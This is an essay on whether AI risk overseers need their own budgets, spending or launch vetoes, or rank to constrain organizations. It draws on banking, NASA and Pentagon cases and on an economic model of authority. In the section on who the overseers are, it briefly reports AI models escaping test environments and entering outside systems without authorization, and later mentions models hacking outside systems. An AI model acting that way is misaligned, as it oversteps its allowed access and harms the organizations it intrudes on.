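# Budget authority and the power of AI risk overseers inside organizations

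## What it means for an overseer to control money or approvals

An AI risk overseer is an official or team responsible for limiting the risks of the AI that an organization builds or uses. Banks, government agencies and AI companies employ such overseers under different titles. Some control money or can block a system's launch, while many can only test, advise and report. A practical question for anyone setting up such a job is whether an overseer with no say over money, computing power or launches can constrain anything.

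To test whether control of money or approvals matters, an organization could give that control to an overseer while keeping the same person in the role and the same written rules about acceptable risk. The control matters if the organization then acts differently, such as by delaying a launch, narrowing it, or dropping a project it would otherwise have finished. If its conduct stays the same, any restraint it shows comes from something else. Real organizations rarely make this comparison cleanly. A board that starts to worry about risk tends to hire a stronger person, write stricter rules and hand over a budget all in the same year, so nobody can tell afterwards which change affected the organization's conduct.

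In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. These deadlines do not establish how much the internal teams may spend or what they may stop.

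### Who the overseers are

A chief information officer (CIO) runs an organization's information technology. In a US federal agency, the CIO is supposed to prevent duplicate systems, insecure software and projects that spend money for years without working. CIOs oversee far more than AI, but a 2014 law, FITARA, gave agency CIOs a say over IT budgets and contracts, so their record helps show how much such a say helps an overseer.

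A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees risk across a firm. In a bank, the job is to keep lenders and traders from running up losses the bank cannot absorb. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how regulators paid growing attention to CROs after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had helped cause.

The chief AI officer (CAIO) is a newer role. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by White House budget director Russell Vought, gave every federal agency 60 days to name one. The harms at issue come mainly from "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. But the CAIO must also promote AI across the agency. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes CAIOs as "change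 agents and AI advocates", so oversight is only part of their job.

Safety teams at AI companies look for ways a model could do serious harm and for methods of preventing it. A model might help someone plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, or it might do damage without anyone asking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

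### Four powers

An overseer may hold any of four powers, and each can exist without the others:

- An own budget is the money, staff and computing power that the overseer can use without asking again.
- Spending approval is the power to approve or refuse what other units spend.
- Release approval is the power to refuse the launch or use of an AI system.
- Standing is the overseer's rank, pay, reporting line, access to the board and protection from dismissal.

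In ordinary speech, "budget authority" can mean having one's own budget, having spending approval, or both. This causes confusion because an overseer can use its own budget to do things and spending approval to stop other people from doing them. Budget certification is similar to spending approval but weaker. The overseer formally judges whether another unit's proposed budget is adequate, and the rules determine what happens if the overseer finds it inadequate.

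Budget authority has an even narrower meaning in US federal law. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) defines it as "authority provided by law to incur financial obligations that will result in outlays", meaning permission to commit public money. Congress votes on this permission rather than on the payments, and an agency may not commit more than Congress has allowed. A CIO who could veto every computer purchase in a department would have a great deal of budget authority in the everyday sense, but the veto would not allow the department to commit any more money.

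The CAIO's job shows that an overseer can have senior standing but little control over money or approvals. Vought requires the CAIO of a large agency to hold a senior executive post or its equivalent, and to serve as vice-chair of the agency's AI governance board. The CAIO gives "guidance on AI investments" to the agency head and the chief financial officer, who are free to ignore it. The CAIO may also certify that a small pilot can go ahead without the full set of risk practices, and may waive particular practices for a particular system. Both powers let systems through with fewer checks. A CAIO who declines to use them leaves the ordinary requirements in force, which is less than a general right to refuse a launch.

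### Compute as a second currency

An overseer inside an AI company may not be able to do much with money alone. Training, testing and running models all take compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips, and teams compete for a limited supply of it. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that compute had been scarce at the company for many years, that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their share, and that the most intense internal conversations are about who gets what. Fortune (2024) reported that an OpenAI safety team never received the 20% of compute it had been promised, and described a regular compute budget that the company reassesses every quarter. Smaller organizations ration compute in much the same way. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, a post by the infrastructure team at the research institute Ai2,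 explains how its scheduler gives projects time budgets and fair shares of the chips.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research (which makes models more powerful), safety research, and customers. Extra compute for safety must therefore come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers worsens their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which also gives safety researchers more time. In the model's baseline, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and taking safety compute from customers and using it early lowers that chance to 51%. I would not rely on those percentages, since they follow from the model's assumptions.

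An overseer's power depends more on its compute allocation than on its cash. A safety team with plenty of cash but no allocation can hire excellent researchers who then have to wait for compute. In the short term, any compute the safety team gains comes from another team in the company, which usually has a product or research deadline to cite.

Outsiders can see little of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the figures.

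### Where overseers sit: the three lines model

Many large organizations place their overseers according to the three lines model, which was called the "three lines of defense" until the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) reissued it. People in the first line provide products and services, take the risks, and remain responsible for managing them. The second line, which includes CROs and compliance officers, supports the first with expertise and also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and answers to the board.

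The model does not fit easily with the idea of a powerful overseer. The IIA writes that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even when the person reports straight to the board. Its companion explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, describes risk staff who set limits and policies as "in the kitchen making sausages". An overseer who gains spending or release approval becomes more involved in management's work, because the overseer now shares in the decision and somebody else has to check it. Internal auditors have their own budget and standing but no approvals. The board hires and fires their chief and funds their plan, and in return they take no management decisions. The second line's listed tasks of support, monitoring and challenge don't guarantee any of the four powers, although the IIA does allow a CRO a direct line to the board.

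In Schuett's version of the three-lines model for an AI company, the first line is the research and product leads, the second is the risk, legal and compliance staff under a chief risk officer, and the third is internal audit. Safety and ethics teams could do second-line work, but Schuett observed in 2022 that they rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies against giving them the job. Schuett also reported the standard criticisms that the second line is too close to the people pursuing profit, often lacks the skill to challenge them, and may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, three quarters of the respondents who knew the model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

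The September 2026 accord has a similar structure. Mascellino lists its four layers as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. None of the four comes with a budget or a right to refuse a launch.

### One launch, four ways

Suppose an insurer has built an AI agent to settle household claims without a human adjuster, and plans to launch it in six weeks. The insurer's head of AI risk distrusts the agent because, in a trial on 400 old claims, it rejected a suspiciously high number from people who wrote in broken English. The sample is too small to prove much, the product chief thinks the pattern is noise, and the company's written rules require only that its systems treat customers fairly.

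An overseer who has her own budget but no other authority can test the agent but cannot make anyone act on the results. She can rerun it on 40,000 old claims, pay two experienced adjusters to grade the refusals, and have a solid answer well before the launch date. The product chief can still read her well-documented warning and launch anyway.

With spending approval alone, she can reject the contract for the cloud capacity that the agent needs, or sign it on condition that a person reviews every refusal. If the company already signed the contract last spring, she can do neither. Even if it is unsigned, the product chief may pay for the capacity from a budget line that she does not review. She must also base her decision on 400 claims, because she has no money for a better test.

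Release approval fits the timing better than budget control does. No matter how the product unit paid for the agent, it stays switched off until the overseer agrees, so the product chief has to convince her rather than the other way round. But she relies on the product unit for her evidence, and everyone can see what each week of delay costs, while nobody sees the wrongly refused claims it prevents. Her veto also may not last if the chief executive can quickly replace her.

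If she instead had standing but none of those powers, she would have a seat among the top executives, a direct line to the board, and a contract that only the board could end. She could present the 400 claims to the directors without fearing for her job. The directors would then decide, and they might well ask for the larger test, which she would have no money to run.

An overseer who can veto a project but never dares to has formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is actual influence over the decision. An overseer can also have real authority without the formal kind, as when a product chief postpones a launch whenever the overseer looks worried. The number of refusals is therefore weak evidence of an overseer's power on its own, because one who never refuses anything may have no influence, or may be so effective that nobody sends her a bad project.

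### Four answers

People who think about overseers disagree over which of these details matters most, and their answers lead to different predictions about the insurer.

One view is that control over money and approvals determines whether an overseer can influence a launch. On this view, the launch changes once she can block it or its funding, regardless of who she is or what the product chief thinks of her personally.

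People who think an overseer's power depends on their standing in the organization would expect a veto to hold if it belongs to an executive whom the board protects, but the same veto to fail if it belongs to someone three levels down.

If an overseer's influence depends on persuasion, the product chief changes plans because the evidence is good and the overseer has been right before. A veto then adds little, and may do harm if the product unit responds by telling the overseer less.

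The last answer is that lasting restraint has to come from a law or a regulator, because the chief executive and the board granted all of the overseer's powers and can take them back when a launch is worth enough. People who hold this view can point to the accord, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as formalizing industry self-regulation. Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

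## The case that control of money and approvals decides

Some people argue that control of money and approvals decides how much an overseer can constrain an organization. They point to disagreements that remain unresolved on launch day, when an overseer whose approval is required can stop the launch by withholding it, but one who can only advise must persuade someone else to stop it.

The overseer's power to refuse would have much of its effect before she used it. A product chief who knows in January that she must sign off in June has good reason to ask her early what she will want to see, and to drop features she would never accept. Spending approval can involve her even earlier, because the unit has to explain its project before it can spend any money.

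The power to withhold approval does little for an overseer who has no facts. If the insurer's overseer has to borrow claims data, adjusters and compute from the product unit, the people she is checking decide how closely she can examine their work, and she will mostly approve it because she lacks the evidence to justify refusing. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, complained when he resigned in 2024 that the team had struggled to get compute.

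People who hold this view accept that a respected overseer can win minor concessions, such as a clearer notice to customers. They doubt that respect is enough when a launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the evidence against it is disputable.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can hold formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, or effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and proposes one. The pair could be a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student. Here the superior can stand for an overseer with release approval and the subordinate for a product unit, although Aghion and Tirole do not discuss risk overseers. The model runs as follows:

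1. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. Doing nothing gives both parties zero. For each party at least one project is bad enough that nobody would choose blindly.
2. The parties want different things. The superior's favorite project gives her a profit of B. The subordinate's favorite gives him a private benefit of b, such as an easier job or better career prospects. If his favorite goes ahead, she can expect αB, where α is above 0 and at most 1. If hers goes ahead, he can expect βb, with β in the same range. High values of α and β mean that their interests largely agree.
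3. Both investigate. The subordinate learns what every project would yield with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The superior does the same with probability E. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase costs more than the last.
4. The subordinate reports as much as he chooses to, and the superior picks a project or none.

With probability E the superior knows the projects and picks her favorite, whatever the subordinate says. With probability (1−E)e only the subordinate knows them, so he proposes his favorite and she accepts it. Otherwise neither knows them and no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is EB + (1−E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort.

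When the superior is uninformed, she accepts the subordinate's proposal because his favorite project is worth αB to her on average, while refusing gives her zero and picking a project at random could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, even though the superior could overrule him at any time.

As an invented example, suppose a product unit knows its projects well, so that e is 0.9, while an overseer with almost no staff has an E of 0.1. The unit gets its way 81% of the time and the overseer gets hers 10% of the time. If better resources raise E to 0.6 while e and her formal authority stay the same, the unit's share falls to 36% and the overseer's rises to 60%.

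Aghion and Tirole also show why a superior may stay ignorant. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. When a product has a short commercial life, every day of checking reduces profit, so she investigates briefly and then approves. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. The model also implies that a firm does best by giving superiors somewhat more people than they can comfortably supervise, because subordinates work harder at finding projects when the boss has no time to interfere. A company could have a similar motive for giving an overseer a veto over forty launches but only three staff.

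The result that an uninformed superior always approves assumes that the subordinate's favorite project is never worse for her than doing nothing. AI overseers should question this assumption, because a dangerous release can be much worse. Aghion and Tirole consider a variation of the model in which one of the plausible projects would cause the superior a loss. She can then withhold consent until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. Approval power is therefore useful even to an uninformed overseer, provided the evidence is "hard", meaning she can verify it instantly and at no cost.

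Hard evidence about AI systems is rare. A product unit's test report shows how the system did on tests that the unit chose, and an overseer without staff or compute has to trust that the unit chose well. If she can rerun the tests and add her own, she has to take much less on trust. On this reasoning, an overseer needs her own budget for a demand for evidence to be worth making.

The model also gives reasons not to give overseers more power in some circumstances. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects. He may also withhold information that would make her investigation easier. In the model, he shares it only if β is greater than e, meaning that he would do better under her favorite project than if she stayed uninformed. The product unit, with an e of 0.9, would share information only if the overseer's preferred project were worth more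 than nine-tenths as much to the unit as its own favorite. A subordinate whom she cannot overrule does not have this reason to withhold information, so an overseer who gains a veto may lose information that people would have given her as an adviser.

Aghion and Tirole offer no data and warn that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting refusals, which has drawbacks, and finding out whose favor people in the organization seek. If control of approvals matters as much as this view holds, product chiefs should start seeking an overseer's favor soon after she gains that control.

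### Finding a flaw and acting on it

A simple calculation shows how evidence and approval power might combine. Suppose that a release has a serious flaw. The chance that the overseer stops it is the chance that she finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that the company acts on her objection. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Advice only: company acts on 0.3 of objections | Release approval: company acts on 0.9 of objections |
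|---|---|---|
| Few staff and little compute: finds 0.1 of flaws | 3% | 9% |
| Enough staff and compute: finds 0.6 of flaws | 18% | 54% |

The figure is 0.9 rather than 1 because a chief executive may sometimes override the veto. Approval power adds only 6 percentage points for an overseer who finds few flaws, but 36 points for one who finds most of them. If a company gave its overseer a veto but no staff, to look careful without spending much, 91% of flawed releases would still go out.

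The two chances may not be independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. An adviser with enough staff and compute could support her objections with better evidence, and the company might then act on 0.7 of them instead of 0.3. She would stop 42% of flawed releases without a veto, and approval power would add only 12 percentage points. Secrecy could have an even larger effect. If product units respond to the veto by hiding problems, and her chance of finding a flaw drops from 0.6 to 0.2, she stops 18% of flawed releases, the same share she would have stopped as an adviser at the original 0.3. The case for approval power is weaker wherever either effect is large.

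### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA received detailed advice on how to give overseers control over both money and approvals. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Warwick reported that investigators found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety. The shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

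The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. According to a summary that SpaceRef published, the authority would have "complete control" over technical requirements and any waivers to them. At the time, the shuttle program could waive its own requirements. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

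The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA headquarters, rather than the shuttle program, to pay for this authority. Spaceflight Now reported that the authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and that the board also wanted NASA's safety office to have independent funding and direct authority over all shuttle safety work. NASA's history gave some grounds for concern about funding. The board noted that in the early 1960s the human space flight program had paid for NASA's office of reliability and quality, which had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. Each program's contractors and project offices then ran their own risk assessment until three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. The funding arrangement left the office dependent on people it was supposed to check, though this history doesn't prove that the arrangement caused the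 office to disappear.

NASA responded by giving technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers outside the programs. This gave engineers a formal say over technical requirements, but the final decision to launch stayed with NASA's administrator. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials did not press their objection, and Discovery returned safely.

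The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the safety record cannot show how much the technical authority contributed. The Discovery decision is more informative about power, because two senior overseers had the expertise to find a hazard and the standing to record their objection, but the launch still went ahead because neither had final authority over it.

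### The Pentagon's research office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes an overseer with a broad legal duty and little control over money. The law requires the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering to supervise research across the department, which requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal 2026. But the Army, Navy and Air Force draw up their own research budgets. The under secretary's staff told GAO that they see only top-line figures, usually with less than two weeks to review them. One official estimated that the staff's own data collection captures 70 to 80% of the services' technology projects.

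Staff gave the example of members of Congress wanting the services to consolidate overlapping work on positioning and navigation, when the research office had no authority to direct the services' investments. Officials said they have to rely on persuasion in such cases. GAO concluded that the office was "hamstrung" by the budget process and by its lack of budget certification authority, and suggested that Congress consider granting that authority. GAO has made related criticisms of the limited budget powers of agency CIOs.

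Certification would let the under secretary review the services' proposed research budgets early and formally judge each one. Congress has already given this power to the Pentagon overseers of three other areas: test facilities, cybersecurity and information technology. An adverse judgment obliges the department to tell Congress what it will do about the problem. It does not block any spending, so the services can still refuse to change their plans, but not without Congress knowing about the problem.

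Even this limited power met strong resistance. Army officials predicted delays, and Navy officials expected a lot of extra work for little benefit. The services wrote that more certification "would restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree", according to *GAO*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article about the audit. Their concern about autonomy is modest evidence that certification would change something, though the officials may just have wanted to avoid the paperwork.

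GAO's evidence has limits. The complaints come largely from the office that would gain the power. Air Force officials disputed them, telling GAO that the research office already gets more data than it has the resources to analyze, and an official from the Pentagon comptroller's office had a similar view. If they are right, certification would add to the data the office cannot fully analyze. GAO also found that the office had neglected powers it already held. For example, it had not issued guidance for its 14 technology roadmaps or told the services how much to invest in each area. The under secretary's job is mainly to steer investment toward shared priorities, so the case shows how hard it is to influence other units' budgets without formal leverage, but it provides much less evidence about stopping something dangerous.

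Some members of Congress have taken up GAO's idea. One section of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would grant budget certification over basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, a narrower range than GAO proposed. The defense secretary would have to report any uncertified budget to Congress within 15 days of the president's budget request. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress had not passed a final version by September 3 (Gettinger, 2026, *FY2027 Defense Budget*).

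### When an overseer becomes a sponsor

Critics of this view worry that an overseer with money will spend it on projects and then want them to succeed. The Pentagon's research office has its own funds for building prototypes, and it judges these programs partly by how many prototypes the services adopt. It reported that the services adopted 42 of 50 projects in fiscal 2023. An office that has to defend its budget with a figure like that would find it hard to argue that one of the 42 should have been stopped.

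Funding projects may not give the office much influence either. In 2021 it created the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve for experiments useful to several services. The office chose and funded the projects, and the services ran them. GAO reports that Navy officials resented choices that did not match Navy priorities. Army officials at first thought the funding was "free money", but in fiscal 2024 they learned that the department would offset it by cutting their other research funds.

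The reply to this objection is that overseers should control money for checking but not money for building. An AI overseer who pays for testers and compute has no product to defend. The Columbia board followed the same principle when it proposed an authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Spending approval is harder to separate, because an overseer who approved a project's budget may be embarrassed to refuse its launch later. She could release the money in stages that depend on test results, or the organization could have someone else decide on the launch. Either would reduce the conflict, but releasing money in stages still gives her a share in the project's decisions.

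### When someone can take the budget back

Whoever gives an overseer a budget and approval power can usually take them away. The Pentagon proposed canceling the experimentation program in 2025, and an official told GAO that it was no longer a priority for senior leaders. Congress weakened the research office less than two years after it opened. The original law let the under secretary set policy on how the department allocated research money and supervise the allocation, but Congress removed that language in the defense act for fiscal 2020.

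People who favor budget authority can answer that withdrawing a power is harder than ignoring advice. A chief executive can disregard a memo without telling anyone, but staff and directors may notice and question a decision to cut the overseer's compute or cancel her veto. Aghion and Tirole analyze a similar arrangement, in which a superior delegates a decision but can take it back at some harm to herself. She does so only when letting the subordinate's decision stand would harm her more. An overseer whose powers are hard to revoke would therefore keep them through most ordinary disagreements.

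By the same reasoning, she is most likely to lose them when a launch is worth the most to the company, because the chief executive will then put up with more to remove whoever is blocking it. A veto that survives fifty disputes over minor products could fail in the first dispute over a flagship model, which may also be the most dangerous thing the company releases. To hold in that case, the veto would need protection that the chief executive cannot remove, such as a legal requirement or a rule that only the board can change.

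## The case for rank and persuasion

If a chief executive can cancel a veto by replacing the person who holds it, the veto is only as strong as that person's position. Some people conclude that the position matters more than the veto. They expect an overseer to be heard, whatever her budget, if she reports to the board, earns as much as other top executives and cannot easily lose her job. Others put less weight on rank and think overseers earn influence by knowing the business and giving managers advice and tools they want to use.

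Both groups doubt that control of money is decisive. The first would advise the insurer to promote its head of AI risk and rewrite her contract, while the second would have her spend more time with the people building the claims agent.

### Rank and protection from dismissal

A senior overseer attends the meetings where projects begin, so she hears about the claims agent before anyone sets a launch date. Colleagues answer her questions because she can take the matter to their bosses. If the chief executive cannot dismiss her, she can also keep objecting after the chief executive sides with the product unit.

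James Lam, a risk consultant, tried to put this protection in writing when he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank. Banking Dive reports that his rule barred the chief executive from hiring or firing the CRO, or changing the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval. Lam also believes Silicon Valley Bank lacked a strong, independent CRO. It had no CRO for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. But the bank also had many uninsured deposits and a securities portfolio exposed to rising interest rates, so its failure is weak evidence of what a CRO would have prevented.

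Junior staff describe their lack of rank as an obstacle. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations who worked on "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on problems such as biased or unexplainable systems. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A junior data scientist had noticed ethical problems but struggled to get them across, and explained that "more senior people are making the decisions".

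The evidence from banks is less clear. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed and interviewed risk officers at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007. Eight of the chief risk officers (CROs) took an active part in strategic decisions, and about two-thirds of them reported directly to the chief executive. Mikes suggests that the reporting line partly reflects support the CRO already has. If so, giving a CRO who lacks that support a more senior reporting line might change little.

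Two of the seven banks compared under pseudonyms in a later study, *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011), fit that suggestion. The CRO of "Bank B" reported to the chief executive, but dealt with measured risks and capital and left strategy to others. At "Goethebank" the CRO reported to the finance chief, yet set the agenda of the board's risk committee and joined discussions of where the whole group should grow. Goethebank was recovering from strategic mistakes and losses at the time, which made its top managers more willing to listen. These two cases show that a reporting line is a poor guide to influence. Economists have also looked for statistical links between CROs' standing and how much risk banks take.

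### How risk chiefs earn influence

Every bank's risk department has some authority because the bank must comply with regulators' rules. Mikes calls a chief risk officer (CRO) who relies mainly on this authority a compliance champion. A business partner is a CRO who helps managers understand what their risks could cost and takes part in major decisions. A CRO may lose credibility as an adviser by relying too heavily on regulation, or may stop policing managers after becoming too much of an adviser.

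The eight influential CROs in Mikes's survey were business partners of two kinds. Four had built detailed models that adjusted each unit's profits for the risks it took, and had persuaded their banks to use the results in planning and in judging performance. The other four distrusted such models. They relied on decades of experience, including knowledge of what had gone wrong before, and looked for problems that no model would catch. Having good performance models did not guarantee influence. At another bank the risk department had completed similar ones, but its CRO was much less involved in strategy.

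However, Mikes measured involvement in decisions rather than restraint. Involvement included helping to set up new ventures, and one influential CRO played a pivotal part in a bank's move into China. The survey also ended just before the financial crisis, and Mikes declined to say which kind of CRO had served a bank better because the crisis was still unfolding.

Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years to see how they gained influence. The risk managers at both banks had similar formal positions, but one group took part in important work across its bank while the other had little presence outside its own specialty. The researchers attribute much of the first group's influence to "toolmaking", which meant adopting tools such as scenarios, reshaping them for the managers who made decisions, and staying involved in their use.

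Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, use the name Saxon Bank for the bank whose risk group had more influence. Its CRO recalled inheriting a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", which wrote histories of risks after the damage was done. The bank later had a central group that checked compliance and experienced specialists who worked inside the business units and advised managers as risks changed. The CRO could challenge decisions but did not make them. During the financial crisis, risk managers worked with the bank's economists on scenarios of how bad it might become. Managers had to answer for their risks at quarterly performance reviews with the chief executive.

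A tool of this kind can influence people even when its maker is absent. The insurer's overseer might give the claims team a test to run each time they change the agent, comparing how often it refuses claims written in fluent and broken English. The team would then see the problem months before launch, when it is easier to fix, and might come to think of it as a fault in their own product. The overseer could do this without a veto, but she would need time, data and someone to build the test, which means either a small budget of her own or a favor from the product unit.

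Kaplan and Mikes go further in praising CROs with little formal power. At the power company Hydro One and the toymaker LEGO, CROs ran workshops where staff from different departments ranked the risks they saw, and senior managers used the rankings to decide where to spend money. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes 2014) traces how the two CROs' roles and tools developed. Kaplan and Mikes conclude from such cases that calls for larger risk budgets and for seats among the top executives "could be misguided". Their conclusion challenges the case for rank as much as the case for budget authority.

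But an AI company should be cautious about copying the humble CRO. Kaplan and Mikes think the role works best where a firm faces many kinds of risk and the CRO needs no particular technical expertise, and neither is true of a team testing whether a model can help make a weapon. Their closest match is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds unmanned spacecraft. Its risk staff had the expertise to argue with project engineers, but they also influenced whether new projects were approved or vetoed and how much money was set aside for reducing risk. Gentry Lee, who led the work, believed he would never have received that authority and those resources if several missions had not failed first.

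Kaplan and Mikes also chose organizations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the active support of top management. Their cases therefore show how an overseer can use such support, but not whether persuasion works without it.

### The argument against a veto

Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former chief risk officer (CRO) of Customers Bank, told Banking Dive that a CRO should "lead by influence, not by authority". The outlet reports that banks once thought the job came with a veto, but that the industry has reconsidered. Holmquist recalled that once he had built enough credibility, he could tell colleagues that a plan did not fit the bank's strategy or would attract regulators' attention, and would find that they were already coming to the same view.

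One reason to prefer influence is that managers may stop worrying about risk if someone else has the job of refusing. A product chief who knows the overseer will catch anything serious can submit whatever the unit has built and wait for an answer. If the overseer only advises, the decision and the blame stay with the person who knows the product best.

The other reason is that people hide plans from those who can block them, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. If the insurer's overseer has a veto, the claims team has a motive to show her the agent late, run only the tests it expects the agent to pass, and keep its doubts out of writing.

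Mikes's "Bank E" shows how one group of risk officers dealt with this problem. The bank made loans of close to a billion dollars, any of which could have destroyed it, and the risk department had to sign off on each one. Its chief credit officer expected deal-makers to exaggerate, and spoke of needing to know when they were "likely not to tell you the truth". The officer held long meetings with them to learn how each one worked and how enthusiasm affected their judgment. The deputy CRO described refusing a loan to an American sugar company with excellent finances because its profits relied on government subsidies. Colleagues grumbled, but the subsidies later ended and the company failed.

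Bank E's officers saw concealment as a drawback of the veto, one they could reduce with skill. They are describing their own successes, and nobody knows how many good loans they refused or what deal-makers would have told an adviser. But deal-makers who want a loan approved also have reason to exaggerate to an adviser whose opinion counts. An overseer with any kind of influence gives people a motive to hide things, and that motive is weakest when the overseer has no influence.

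Giving up a veto doesn't ensure that people will share their plans, either. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. These staff generally lacked authority to require changes, yet product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when there was little time to change it. Academics had repeatedly criticized one part of a large company for racial bias in its algorithms, yet a director there said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team.

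### Separate or embedded safety teams

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. The team researched how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever, a co-founder, had already lost much of his influence at the company. After the resignations, OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research organization. Critics took this as a sign that the company was not serious about safety, but several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

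The argument for embedding safety researchers resembles the argument for Saxon Bank's specialists. A researcher who works beside the people training a model learns about their plans early and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. She may also share their tools and computing power instead of competing for them. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that joining a project at the design stage had gone well. One thought early involvement would prevent most of the anger that late objections cause.

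Critics answer that an embedded researcher works for the people she is supposed to check. The Information noted that OpenAI's new structure appeared to put more power directly under its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had also announced a safety committee to advise the board, but its four members, Altman and three other directors, made up half of that board.

Responsible-AI staff on product teams had faced a similar problem years earlier. They told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in standard product measures, such as clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left. A safety researcher in the same position could find it easier to defend work that improves the product than work that delays it.

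Banks offer a way to reduce the conflict. Saxon Bank and the other two commercial and private banks that Kaplan and Mikes describe kept both independent and embedded risk staff. The independent staff could challenge a decision that their embedded colleagues had helped to shape. An AI company could do the same by placing most safety researchers in product and research teams while a smaller group, with its own compute and a separate reporting line, reran the most important tests. This would cost more than either arrangement alone and lose some of the goodwill that makes embedding attractive.

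### What responsible-AI staff have reported

Early responsible-AI work depended heavily on persuasion because the people doing it had few other means of influence. When Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, 14 were working on their initiatives alone and 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs. Some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. One circulated screenshots of bad results to win support.

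The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had developed similar methods. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. These methods could work, but the results depended on the personalities involved, and staff sometimes stopped trying with teams that showed no interest. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

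Persuasion did not remove the need for money either. When a dataset was flawed, staff without their own funds sometimes had to convince the product team to pay for a new one from its project budget. The team could agree that the data was a problem and still refuse to pay.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed how a company could improve. Several groups wanted many people, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, with no other consideration overruling the veto. Their support is unsurprising, since the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI. But they were also familiar with the limits of persuasion, and they wanted the power that advocates of persuasion advise overseers to give up.

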